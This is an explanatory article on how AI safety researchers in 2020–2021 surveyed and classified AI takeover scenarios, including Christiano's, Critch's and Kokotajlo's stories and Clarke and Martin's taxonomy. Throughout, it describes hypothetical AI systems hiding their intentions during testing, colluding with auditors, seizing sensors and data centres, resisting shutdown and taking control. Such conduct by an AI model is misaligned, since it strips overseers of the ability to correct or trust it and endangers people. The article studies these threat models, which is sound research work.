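# How researchers classified and surveyed AI takeover scenarios, 2020–2021

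## The takeover stories researchers had to compare by 2021

An AI takeover scenario is an account of how AI systems could come to control the future against the wishes of the people who built them. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep AI systems doing what people want, and in AI governance, who study the laws and institutions around AI, write these accounts because a sequence of events is easier to examine than a general worry about powerful machines. For years, most of the discussion focused on one scenario, in which a single machine suddenly surpasses humanity. Several others appeared between 2019 and 2021, nearly all in blog posts, and even specialists found it hard to say how they differed. In 2020 and 2021, a few researchers tried to organize the scenarios. Some asked colleagues how likely each one was, and some sorted them by what happens in them.

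### The terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second half of that definition covers the stories in which people go on living, often comfortably, but no longer have a say in what happens. Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin, who published the main classification of the scenarios in 2021, defined an AI takeover as an outcome in which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. Some catastrophes involving AI are not takeovers, such as a war between AI-equipped militaries that ends humanity without putting any AI system in control.

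Developers train a modern AI system by choosing a training objective, which is a score for behaviour, and running an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the system until it scores well. They do not write its goals in directly, so it can end up with an undesirable one. Under outer misalignment, the objective does not reward what people want. For example, a policing system scored on lowering the number of reported crimes can do so by discouraging people from reporting them. Under inner misalignment, the system ends up with a goal different from the objective it was trained on. The usual analogy is human evolution, which selected for the spread of genes but produced people who care about many other things. The distinction is loose, and Paul Christiano, who wrote three of the stories below, has said that he has no precise definition of either term.

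A system, company or state has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead is large enough for it to defeat all opposition and control the world. A warning shot is a small or medium accident that shows AI systems are unsafe before a catastrophe happens. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly familiar abilities to far more than human ones. A fast takeoff includes a sudden jump far above the past trend. A slow takeoff has no such jump, but it can still mean a few years of upheaval.

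### The single superintelligence

The best-known AI takeover story is the one people remember from *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. In a world much like today's, one project trains one AI system. The system learns to improve itself, each improvement makes the next one easier, and it soon surpasses humans at every task. Its goal, perhaps to maximise the production of something, is not one that people would endorse. It probably understands what people would have preferred, but this knowledge does not change its goal. By then it has a decisive strategic advantage, and nobody can undo what follows. Researchers nicknamed this the "brain-in-a-box" scenario. Bostrom's book also contains many other scenarios.

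In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) identified three features of the classic case: misalignment as the source of danger, a sharp discontinuity in capabilities, and the conclusion that catastrophe is likely. In Adamczewski's view, the discontinuity is crucial because without it, it is hard to explain how a single system gets so far ahead of everyone else. Newer arguments dropped the discontinuity. By Adamczewski's account, Christiano and Katja Grace still worried about misalignment but argued that humans could lose control even if progress were gradual, while other writers proposed dangers unrelated to misalignment.

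### Gradual failure: the stories of 2019

Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had laid out his alternative on 17 March 2019 in *What failure looks like*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. It contains two stories in which society deploys AI widely before anything goes badly wrong.

Part 1 of *What failure looks like* begins with a difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and see which works. Trial and error is less useful for helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because it gives no quick signal of success. Machine learning greatly strengthens trial-and-error problem-solving, so institutions get better at hitting measurable stand-ins for what people care about, such as profit, reported satisfaction and a feeling of security. For a while, people notice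 when a stand-in no longer matches the real goal, and they correct it. Then the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning, and automated systems take over that work too, again by pursuing something measurable. Companies end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators, police forces suppress complaints, and states that try to slow the process fall behind economically and militarily. People really do get richer for a time, and the story has no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Humanity may well survive, but with its values as one weak force among many. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

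Part 2 adds a second mechanism. Training searches a vast number of possible ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. If the search found a system that sought influence for its own sake and understood its situation, that system would also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Christiano said he did not know how often this would happen. He noted that training modifies systems gradually, so they might acquire roughly the right goals before they are sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But influence is useful for a great many goals, and few of those goals match the intended one, which makes influence-seeking systems more likely. Tests are poor at filtering them out, because if people hand more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved, an influence-seeking system does best by seeming well behaved.

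At first these systems are useful and look harmless. A few fail visibly (an automated company runs off with its money, for example), but if people handle the small failures well, they may never get a medium-sized one as a warning. The catastrophe begins during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when for the first time humanity could not recover from many automated systems failing together. Some systems fail, the disruption puts others in unfamiliar conditions, and those fail too. Unlike an ordinary breakdown of complicated machinery, this one leaves behind capable influence-seeking systems that nobody can get rid of. Christiano also sketched a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order one day and nothing happens.

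Christiano did not offer either story as a forecast in the ordinary sense. Near the end of *What failure looks like*, he conceded that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that removing almost any single factor he listed would still leave some risk. This makes the stories hard to classify or assign a probability to, because it is not obvious how much of a story has to come true before it counts as having happened.

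In an early analysis of takeoff speeds, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had reasoned that one might expect many powerful systems rather than one if AI progress is gradual and widely shared, because a slow takeoff gives developers time to license out copies and competitors time to catch up. Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed in "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage", posted on 23 August 2019. He assumed, for argument's sake, that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He claimed that several times in the past three centuries, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. Naval fleets, for example, became obsolete within a decade or so of each new type of ship. At 10 to 100 times the pace, a thirty-year lead would be equivalent to a lead of about four months to three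 years, and technology projects sometimes have leads that long.

In Kokotajlo's story, the leading AI companies keep their own research secret while still using what everyone else publishes. Investors or governments fund them, so they don't have to sell anything that would reveal their secrets. Spying and leaks shrink their lead but don't eliminate it. Eventually one project becomes able to take over the world, and if its AI is misaligned, the AI may take over instead. Given a gradual takeoff, Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would gain this ability, whether or not it was used, at 30 per cent or more.

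Kokotajlo later decided that a central step in his argument was wrong, because he had treated a lead in hoarded ideas as if it were a lead in time. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a stock of secrets that once gave a three-year lead gives a lead of less than four months. He compared this to two cars accelerating onto a motorway with a strong wind behind both. If the wind, which represents public research, supplies most of the push, the front car's lead grows in metres but shrinks sharply in seconds. He still thought the outcome possible, particularly if one company did roughly 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start, but he withdrew the original version of his argument. One of the stories in the collection had therefore lost much of its original support before anyone classified it. It still belongs in a classification, which records what could happen rather than what is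 likely, but its place in a table beside the others doesn't mean it is equally well supported.

### The stories of spring 2021

On 31 March 2021 Critch, a mathematician and former research fellow at Yudkowsky's institute, published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which contains a set of stories with no single villain, human or machine. The most enduring is the Production Web. In it, competing software firms sell a "management assistant" that reads a company's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly, and companies that hold back lose ground. The most automated firms, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, increasingly trade with one another, until together they can operate without outside input. Each of these firms, loosely speaking, maximises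 production in its sector.

The cheap, plentiful goods are part of the trouble, because American-style antitrust law is based on harm to consumers and nobody can point to any. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or only appease them. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended, and too essential to everyone's basic needs, to shut down. Machines then gradually use up resources that humans need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

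Critch told this story three times, changing the details but not the ending. In one version, engineers automate themselves out of their jobs before managers do. In another, banks become automated instead of being bypassed, and governments demand better reporting but relax the rules when laxer countries start to boom. Critch calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue to its end no matter who carries out which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person is distracted, the others keep walking and the straggler hurries to catch up. In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce, and Critch argued that repairing or shutting down one AI system or one company might do nothing to stop it.

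The Flash Economy is the same story, but it takes place over about a year and a half. A company releases open-source bargaining software to promote its digital currency, and developers use it to build automated organisations that arrange deals for a cut of the profits. Five of these organisations exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90 many can predict how human institutions will behave, and soon some run anonymous news sites that leak true information to push companies into doing business with them. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. One buys real estate firms and builds free houses, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. The public is delighted, and officials who object can't stop it. In the second year three of the organisations start covering the Earth with factories that build factories, and they divide the planet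 and the space above it into three cones to avoid fighting. Humans run out of the same necessities as in the earlier story.

Critch's post also describes a "flash war", in which two countries' automated deterrence systems escalate a malfunction into annihilation. No AI system ends up in charge in this scenario, and Clarke and Martin did not include it among the seven they classified.

Critch's post prompted Christiano to publish a story he had written some months earlier. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* appeared on 7 April 2021 and gives the most detailed account in the set of how a society might fix problem after problem and still lose. Machine learning runs factories, investment and weapons procurement in a boom that people soon cannot follow, so they judge the systems by results. In early accidents, an automated adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes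 with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city so long as the reports from it look fine. Trainers respond sensibly to these accidents by penalising fraud that comes to light later, adding cameras and satellites, and auditing the auditors.

The remedies work for years, but they also turn the whole system into one that aims to keep any trouble from being reported. Machines build the sensors, maintain the records and interpret the warnings, and people can no longer tell a real warning from a false one. Early on, people could still halt the boom, but they would become militarily irrelevant unless China halted too. Eventually the AI systems find that controlling the sensors is the surest way to keep the reports good. They seize data centres, replace the data with perfect news, and kill or stop anyone who would interfere.

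In Christiano's story, alignment is harder than he expects, society is more competent than he expects, and the outcome is worse than he expects. He placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of those scales. He thought the assumption behind its title, that every system pursues a natural extension of its training objective, was one of the least realistic parts. He also thought a messier family of stories was likely, in which AI systems commit fraud and theft everywhere while people shout at each other and the means of correction break down early. He said such a story would be worth writing out, but he did not write one.

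### Why anyone wanted them sorted

By the summer of 2020 the classic story no longer represented the field's view, and no one could say which story did. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, criticised the classic story in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). His main objection to the brain in a box was that AI systems will probably improve gradually, in which case developers should meet weaker versions of the same problem first and have a chance to learn from them. Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, had already written about the shift in arguments that Adamczewski traced. He thought that it was weak evidence against the importance of the whole subject if the early proponents had changed their minds, but less troubling if they had only changed their emphasis.

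The replacement scenarios had received far less scrutiny. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett, who ran the scenario survey, complained that most of them existed only as blog posts, without the detail of a book or the rigour of peer review, and that it was unclear which ones experts found plausible. Working out what even one post claimed took effort. In July 2020, someone compiled a digest of the comments on Christiano's 2019 post and felt the need to stress that the systems in part 1 were neither narrow nor lacking in agency, evidently because readers had assumed otherwise. Clarke spent about seventy hours on a separate clarification of the same post and talked to about ten people while working on it.

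Critch's stories ran into the same difficulty within days. Christiano asked why any company would be maximising production if its AI systems were faithful to its shareholders, and why a loyal automated chief executive would not explain to the board what was happening. He thought the story looked like ordinary misalignment in individual systems. Critch replied that he had meant a failure of bargaining, in which each board tells its fairly well-aligned system to stop checking in because rival boards are doing the same, though all of them wish they could agree to slow down. He conceded that the posts should have said so more plainly. I think the fact that two experienced researchers disagreed about what goes wrong in one short story is a strong argument for sorting such stories.

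### The order of events

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent out their scenario survey in August 2020. Critch's stories followed on 31 March 2021 and Christiano's on 7 April. Also in April, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) instead set out a report-length argument in six premises, which a reader could accept or reject one at a time. In May a second survey asked researchers how likely a catastrophe was, rather than which form it would take. The results of the scenario survey came out on 8 June. Clarke and Martin published their classification on 8 September and a follow-up on the scenarios' assumptions nine days later.

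The survey's respondents answered more than seven months before the Production Web, the Flash Economy and Christiano's second set of failures were public, so the survey could not include them. It offered three of the seven scenarios that Clarke and Martin sorted: the single superintelligence and the two parts of *What failure looks like*. Kokotajlo's story was a year old by then but was not a separate option. Respondents who thought a slow, single-winner takeover was the most likely outcome, or who already had something like the Production Web in mind, could record that only under "other scenarios".

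## Sorting the scenarios by speed, number of systems and goals

About a year after the scenario survey went out, *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compared the seven scenarios to find questions that would tell them apart. The method, which is easy to repeat, was to answer the same questions about every scenario and check whether any two had the same answers.

### The questions

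Clarke and Martin sorted the scenarios by whether the takeoff is fast or slow, whether one AI system or many take over, and what goals the systems pursue, including whether they are outer or inner misaligned. They claimed that these criteria are enough to distinguish all the stories in their set.

Critch had already sorted scenarios by speed and number of systems in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He combined slow and fast takeoffs with unipolar and multipolar ones, and told stories only for the multipolar half. But he asked readers not to focus too much on speed, because he thought the same competitive process could play out at any pace. He numbered the Flash Economy as version 1d of the Production Web, so sorting by speed puts two versions of one story in opposite halves of the classification. This is useful for judging how much time people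 would have to respond, but less useful for working out what needs fixing.

The number of systems describes how a scenario ends. Kokotajlo's scenario begins with many AI systems spread through the economy, but it counts as unipolar because one eventually gets far enough ahead to defeat the rest.

On goals, Clarke and Martin treated outer alignment as a matter of degree, with a training objective being better aligned the more it produces the behaviour people want. They acknowledged Richard Ngo's argument that it is not clear what a "safe" objective would be. Christiano raised a related worry, telling Critch that it was a bit weird to call a system "outer misaligned" at all, since most possible systems don't come from a method that divides neatly into outer and inner parts.

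Clarke and Martin also listed six variables that they did not use to sort the scenarios. Two of these, agency and generality, could not have distinguished the scenarios, because all seven, including part 1 of *What failure looks like*, feature highly agentic, generally capable systems. Agency here means having large-scale objectives in the physical world and being able to carry out long-term plans for them without help. Generality means being broadly capable, not only in a narrow domain.

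This uniformity comes from the choice of stories. Clarke and Martin thought a takeover by non-agentic AI implausible, because such systems are by definition worse than humans at planning. They would have liked more stories about agentic but narrow AI, which few people had written. They also suggested that systems that never formed coherent large-scale goals might cause disorganised breakdowns, or might "wirehead", tampering with their own reward signal without trying to seize anything else. Adding such cases to the collection would make agency useful for sorting the scenarios.

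The other four are competitive pressure, how the takeover becomes irreversible, how similar the AI systems are to one another, and whether they cooperate or fight. Clarke and Martin refer to the first two throughout their descriptions. They left the last two for later work, although these might have helped to separate the multipolar stories. In the Flash Economy, the leading systems explicitly agree to divide the planet. It is much less clear whether the systems cooperate in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, where they end up seizing the sensors. When a reader asked why its machines all seemed to be on the same team, Christiano replied that they were not. He said they fight all the time, mostly in dull ways, such as the marketing systems of McDonald's and Burger King competing for customers. But many of them do better if humans are deluded, so they tend to bring that about. He had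 no strong view on whether they would coordinate explicitly.

### The table and its eight cells

The table below reconstructs the sorting. It has eight rows for seven stories because Clarke and Martin described two versions of the brain-in-a-box story. The last column comes from their descriptions and is not a sorting criterion.

| Story | Speed | Systems that take over | Misalignment | When humans can no longer recover |
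|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box, outer version | Fast | One | Outer | Once the system has rapidly become superintelligent |
| Brain in a box, inner version | Fast | One | Inner | The same |
| Flash Economy | Fast | Many | Outer | By the second year, when the factories are too well defended |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Slow | Many | Outer | No single moment |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Slow | Many | Outer | When the systems can control the sensors and stop anyone who interferes |
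| Production Web | Slow | Many | Outer | When humans cannot stop the factories |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Slow | Many | Inner | During a crisis such as a war or a serious cyberattack |
| Kokotajlo's soft takeoff | Slow | One | Either | When one system gains a decisive strategic advantage |

If each variable has only two values, there are two times two times two, or eight, possible combinations. The stories fill them unevenly.

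| | Outer misaligned | Inner misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, one system | Brain in a box | Brain in a box |
| Fast, many systems | Flash Economy | (none) |
| Slow, one system | Kokotajlo's soft takeoff | Kokotajlo's soft takeoff |
| Slow, many systems | *What failure looks like*, part 1; *Another (outer) alignment failure story*; Production Web | *What failure looks like*, part 2 |

The top row contains one sequence of events with two possible causes. Clarke and Martin suspected that most people who find the brain in a box plausible worry more about the inner version, as Yudkowsky says he does. But they were not sure the difference matters in practice, since either system would seek influence and be able to take it. The one possible exception they offered was that an outer-misaligned system might have a goal people can understand, such as maximising production, so someone could bargain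 with it or blackmail it early on by threatening that goal. An outside observer would struggle to tell the two cases apart. The distinction matters more to the people training the system, who need to know whether to repair the objective or find out why the system did not adopt it.

None of the stories is fast, multipolar and inner-misaligned, and Clarke and Martin did not supply one, though the definitions allow it. A breakthrough could spread to several developers within months, and each could train a system that picks up its own arbitrary goal.

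Whether the cell is empty depends on how one reads the Flash Economy. Clarke and Martin coded it as outer misaligned because its systems "successfully" pursue the objective of maximising production and exchange. Critch wrote that this objective is only a loose description, and that the systems' "true objectives are actually large and opaque networks of parameters" which training had tuned to yield productive business practices. If those networks pursue something that only correlated with productivity during training, the misalignment is inner and the Flash Economy belongs in the empty cell. Critch used nearly the same sentence about the Production Web, which by the same reasoning would be grouped with part 2 of *What failure looks like*. He later explained to Christiano that he had meant a bargaining failure among fairly well-aligned systems. That doesn't fit well in either column, because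 the alignment variable describes individual systems and Critch attributed much of the problem to interactions between them.

Sorting by speed raises a different problem, because a two-way split needs a cutoff. Christiano guessed that the stretch from a "kind of weird" world to runaway technological change would take 3 to 30 years, and he centred his 2021 story on the three-year end. The Flash Economy takes about a year and a half. Clarke and Martin asked about a jump above the past trend, not about duration, so the two stories can fall on different sides of the cutoff without contradiction. A very steep climb with no jump is harder to place, because the classifier has to decide whether "fast" means a sudden jump or a short duration. *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, a later post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses a report in which Tom Davidson forecasts a climb of this kind, with people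 handing large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants of nearly human ability.

The variables are also not independent. A note under Clarke and Martin's post addresses Kokotajlo's question of how much a lead is worth when everything moves faster. According to the note, a faster takeoff would probably speed up AI development more than it speeds up the sharing of improvements with rivals. That would make a multipolar outcome less likely, though how much less is highly uncertain. The eight cells should therefore not be treated as equally likely, and a row with few stories may just describe a less likely kind of world.

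### Three stories in one cell

Three of the seven stories are slow, multipolar and outer misaligned. If each variable has only two values, Clarke and Martin's claim that three variables are enough to distinguish the stories is therefore false. They kept the claim by treating outer misalignment as a scale. The best objectives on the scale reward systems for really trying to help their operators, while the worst, such as maximising the number of paperclips, capture nothing anyone values.

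They introduced the idea of a "sensory window" to place the stories on this scale. The window is the part of the world that a training objective can measure and therefore score. The measurements could be a huge set of camera feeds, together with human feedback and figures such as GDP, unemployment and approval ratings. Training selects systems that make these measurements look good. If the window is wide and detailed, the easiest way to do that may be to keep much of the world in decent order, but if it is narrow, a system can neglect or wreck whatever lies outside it.

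Clarke and Martin ranked the stories by their windows, from largest to smallest. In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, the window is very large and well defined, so the world keeps looking fairly good to people while they lose influence. It is smaller in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, where sufficiently capable systems find it easier to take over the sensors than to improve the world. It is narrower still in the Production Web, because training rewards output regardless of human approval. Part 2 of *What failure looks like* comes last because its systems have arbitrary goals.

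Putting part 2 at the end of the line changes what the line measures. The first three stories differ in how bad the training objective is. In part 2, according to Clarke and Martin, it is not crucial whether the objective was any good, because the systems learned something else. In all four stories, the systems end up with goals that differ from what people want. The size of that difference could replace the outer and inner labels for readers who only want to know how bad things get. Kokotajlo's story has no fixed place on the line, since the system that wins could be more or less misaligned.

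The ranking is open to question. The examples of objectives in part 1 are crude: reported crimes, reported life satisfaction and wealth on paper. Christiano's 2021 story has far more thorough measurements, including recordings of auditors' emails and a hundred spare cameras for any one that fails, and there is "basically no chance" of a visible power grab getting past them. Going by these descriptions, the window looks wider in the 2021 story than in part 1. The endings better support the opposite ranking, since humans may survive part 1 but are dead or powerless in the later story. However, a window size inferred from the ending can't then be used to predict that ending.

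### What should get worse along the scale

Clarke and Martin drew four conclusions about what happens as misalignment worsens. The best supported is that the point of no return comes earlier. In Christiano's 2021 story, the systems have to take control and also keep everything inside the window looking fine. If the window is smaller, they have less to fake, so less capable systems can do both. If capabilities rise over time, systems will reach that lower level sooner. The systems in the Production Web don't have to make anything look fine, so they can start using up water and oxygen as soon as humans are unable to stop them.

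An appendix to *Another (outer) alignment failure story* supports this reasoning. Christiano considered an AI system that behaves well in training only as a way to gain power for some unrelated purpose. Such a system only has to stop people from reclaiming the resources it controls and doesn't need to corrupt the sensors, so he expected failure to come somewhat earlier. He expected the same of a system whose goal concerns only the data reaching its own copy, which would have to seize its own hardware but not every camera in the world.

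The argument is weaker at the last step. Clarke and Martin said that part 2 of *What failure looks like* reaches the point of no return sooner than any of the outer-misaligned stories, because its systems only need to prevent humans from taking back control. But they had just said the same of the systems in the Production Web. The crisis in part 2 might explain the earlier timing, since a weakened society is easier to defeat, but then the timing depends on the crisis rather than the degree of misalignment. They also pointed out that sufficiently capable systems could take over in part 2 without a crisis. If the systems learned similar goals or were good at cooperating, they could pool their abilities and succeed even earlier.

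The second conclusion is that a narrow window makes warning shots more likely or more severe, because training penalizes fewer kinds of accident and so more accidents happen. This holds only if people can see things that training does not score. The investor in the Ponzi scheme discovers the fraud when he tries to withdraw his money, and the discovery becomes part of the training objective only then. Each warning shot that people act on therefore widens the window, so it is awkward to assign a single width to a whole story.

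Clarke and Martin stated that this conclusion assumes companies deploy AI systems before the systems can foresee that an accident would get them shut down. They thought this plausible because companies can make money by deploying early. The notes under the post consider what happens if the assumption fails. If long-term planning comes naturally to AI systems from the start, the factory's AI and the auditor's AI would both work out that someone would eventually catch them colluding, and both would wait. Nearly every system might start deceiving its operators soon after deployment, and there would be very few warning shots, however bad the training objective. The notes also question whether small disasters are useful at all. An AI adviser that misleads politicians, or a weapons system that malfunctions, might damage trust and institutions so much that society becomes less able to respond to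 the next problem.

The support for the third conclusion, about human survival, is uneven. Clarke and Martin considered extinction the only likely outcome of the Production Web, because keeping humans alive uses resources that could go into production. For part 1, they put the chance that AI systems would leave some humans alone at "maybe 50:50", because extinction would be hard to hide from such a detailed window. This is a reason to think survival more likely than in the other stories, but it does not establish a probability of one half. They gave no calculation, so the figure is best read as "could go either way". In a later comment, one of them cited it as a 50:50 chance of human extinction, without further support.

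A comment on Christiano's 2019 post gives another reason to doubt that part 1 is the mild case. The commenter complained that the wording misled readers into thinking no robot armies were involved, and argued that if badly aligned systems end up with the world's resources, they must also control military force that humanity cannot overcome. On that reading, part 1 does have a point of no return, even if nobody notices it passing, and it looks more like the 2021 story than it does in the table.

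Finally, Clarke and Martin concluded that competitive pressure must be stronger, or AI progress faster, in the worse stories, because something has to explain why people carry on despite more frequent and more serious warnings. The plot needs this to make sense, but that doesn't show that the pressure would actually exist. The ranking also changed in the follow-up, where Martin gave Christiano's 2021 story weaker pressure than part 1 because the people in it put so much joint effort into patching mistakes.

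According to the notes, the inner-misaligned systems of part 2 might also be more violent, since they don't need to keep the sensor readings looking good. However, AI systems fighting humans for control of the sensors could be hard to distinguish from AI systems crushing human opposition in general.

### Comments and corrections

Rohin Shah, who was summarizing the post for the Alignment Newsletter, raised what he called a nitpick. Clarke and Martin had written that Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI elaborated on part 2 of *What failure looks like*. Shah thought the report's analysis applied to all the scenarios, though arguably not to the multipolar ones. One of the two authors agreed that it probably covered everything except the brain in a box. Carlsmith seemed to assume that people deliberately deploy dangerous systems on a large scale, and many of the corrective mechanisms in the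 report would have no time to work if a single system's abilities grew explosively. The author quoted a passage in which Carlsmith declined to assume any of several conditions common in earlier writing. Shah answered that declining to assume these conditions is different from assuming they are false.

Carlsmith agreed with Shah. He had meant his analysis to cover basically all of these situations, whether the misalignment was inner or outer, the systems one or many, and the takeoff fast or slow, as long as the systems ended up seeking power and this led to an existential catastrophe. He had discussed deployment decisions and warning shots to answer people who think there is nothing to worry about without a "brain in a box".

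The correction matters to anyone using the table because Carlsmith's argument is about a condition that can hold in any of the eight cells. An estimate of that condition's probability is therefore not an estimate for part 2. The same caution applies to any general argument for AI risk that resembles one of the stories.

Another commenter objected to the whole exercise, arguing that sorting only bad outcomes hides how gradually they shade into good ones. In this commenter's view, the Flash Economy is not far from the world of Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes advanced AI as a collection of services, and AI systems that trade would learn to gain resources by providing what others want. The commenter added that people had also feared Standard Oil, the railroad trusts and IBM would end up owning everything, but that competition and innovation usually stopped such companies.

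The author who replied partly agreed, accepting that the ending of part 1 is ambiguous and that something like modern civilisation might continue in it. If people can keep correcting AI systems by withholding rewards when they misbehave, the commenter's trading economy could work, and a world of many AI systems could stay good indefinitely. But the author expected outcomes to fall into two groups, because people either keep control of the future or lose more and more of it. The author also rejected the comparison with old monopolies, because those companies were not run by power-seeking non-humans.

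The reply offers little evidence for the two groups beyond the idea that losses of control tend to continue. The commenter's point is also harder to dismiss because of how Clarke and Martin separated their three multipolar stories. A slow, multipolar world in which people and AI systems coexist has the same speed and number of systems as part 1, and differs only in how well aligned the systems are. Clarke and Martin treat alignment as continuous and don't say how far along the scale a takeover begins. Small differences in alignment might still grow into very different futures, as the author believed, but a collection containing only takeovers can't show whether they do.

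Clarke and Martin warned at the start of their post that much of it interpreted other people's scenarios and could be wrong, and they asked for corrections. In a later edit, they wrote that they had received none so far, although Carlsmith's comment shows that at least one attribution was too narrow. They thanked Christiano for conversations and feedback but didn't mention Kokotajlo or Critch in their acknowledgements. Their answers for Critch's two stories are the easiest in the table to dispute.

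## Finding what each scenario assumes about people and technology

Martin wrote the follow-up of 17 September 2021 with Clarke's help and used the same seven scenarios. Speed, number of systems and goals distinguish most of the scenarios, but they don't explain why nobody stops the takeover. For each scenario, Martin asked what people would have to do, and what the AI systems would have to be able to do, for it to happen.

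### The four characteristics

*Crucial decisions* are identifiable human choices that lead to the takeover, such as releasing a dangerous system or responding to an accident with a small fix when a ban was possible. *Competitive pressure* is the strength of the incentives to keep deploying AI despite the danger. The two overlap when, for example, a government relaxes its rules because a neighbouring country is booming. It makes a crucial decision in response to competitive pressure, and adds to the pressure on other governments.

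*Takeover capabilities* are the abilities AI systems need to seize control from wherever they start. *Hackability* is the extent to which people can correct misbehaviour with short-term, case-by-case fixes, such as adding cameras or adjusting a reward. The term does not refer to breaking into computers. Someone has to notice the problem early and find a fix that works, and Martin wrote mostly about finding the fix.

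Martin suggested that a scenario is less plausible if many decisions all have to go wrong, and more plausible if it happens whatever people choose at most stages. He did not try to predict what governments and companies would choose. The Production Web does well on this test. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch compared competitive pressure to a control loop, a mechanism that keeps pushing a process back on course. However, the number of decisions depends on how finely one divides them. For example, "Inadequate response to warning signs" is one entry in Martin's table, but it covers years of separate choices by many companies and states.

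### What slow stories need instead of speed

A brain-in-a-box scenario assumes very little about how people respond, because once the misaligned system is running, its abilities grow too quickly for anyone to act.

Without that sudden growth, misaligned systems work in the economy for years. Some cause accidents, and people have time to repair or withdraw them, so the writer has to explain why so many companies and governments keep using them. Martin's central finding was that in slow scenarios people respond for a long time but ineffectively, whereas in fast ones they lack the time to respond. Slow scenarios therefore need stronger competitive pressure than fast ones do.

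The AI systems can be less capable in scenarios where people have already given them money, factories and drones before any conflict starts. A system starting with nothing probably needs to be very good at persuasion or hacking, because it has to gain control of resources that belong to others. Systems that already run much of the economy might only need robotics or biotechnology good enough to defeat their opponents with the resources they already control. People who have forgotten how to run things themselves are also easier to displace. In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, the systems need no takeover capability, because people gradually hand over control.

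Slow stories also need an explanation of how dangerous systems get through testing. Carlsmith thought the question was whether companies' tests would be good enough to rule out power-seeking in every situation the systems later met, rather than whether companies would deliberately release systems that were already misbehaving openly. Martin suggested that tests might fail because the world outside differs too much from the training environment, or because bad behaviour takes longer to appear than training lasts. The systems might also understand that people would shut them down for misbehaving, and hide their intentions. Slow stories therefore depend on technical assumptions as well as social ones.

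Martin's rough rule was that if competitive pressure is weaker and people make better decisions, disaster requires more capable AI systems and an alignment problem that is harder to fix. This trade-off does not make fast and slow takeovers equally likely. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which sets out the best case its authors could find for a strategy they attributed to OpenAI, cites the extra time as a reason to think a slow takeoff is much safer. Anyone who finds a slow takeover plausible has to explain why people would waste that time.

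### The brain in a box and the Production Web

The table below condenses Martin's entries for the two scenarios.

| Characteristic | Brain in a box | Production Web |
|---|---|---|
| Crucial decisions | Developing transformative AI, then deploying it unless it escapes | Developing it, automating on a large scale, and responding inadequately to warning signs and small disasters |
| Competitive pressure | Possibly a race beforehand, but unimportant after release | Strong incentives to keep deploying, with no real pressure to fix small errors |
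| Takeover capabilities | Able to gain a decisive or major advantage from almost nothing | Able to do so from a strong starting position |
| Hackability | Irrelevant, because there is no time for fixes | Similar to part 1 of *What failure looks like*, which Martin rated moderate |

In the brain-in-a-box story, the important decisions come before or at release. A developer might release the system to make money, but Martin also considered terrorism, crime, ideology and a last-ditch attempt at deterrence as motives. The system might also persuade people to let it out during testing. Skeptics of this scenario will probably question whether any system could improve so suddenly and defeat the world with almost no resources.

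The Production Web assumes less about the machines, so readers are more likely to doubt the years of human inaction. In one version, governments find that they can't shut down the automated companies without fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. This explains why nobody stops the companies late in the story. Competitive pressure explains why nobody stops them earlier, when it would have been much easier. Critch wanted to reduce that pressure to a "tolerable level" as well as align each system, but said more work was needed to establish what that level would be in any given industry. Martin's table has the same problem, because "strong" doesn't specify a level.

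The hackability entry is also debatable. The Production Web ends in extinction, which part 1 may not, yet Martin thought alignment was about equally hackable in both. He attributed the worse ending to companies putting less work into fixes when under strong pressure. Another reader could conclude that the fixes would have failed even with more work. Critch's story describes too few attempted fixes to settle the question. The answer would determine whether to spend money on better techniques or on getting companies to use the ones they have.

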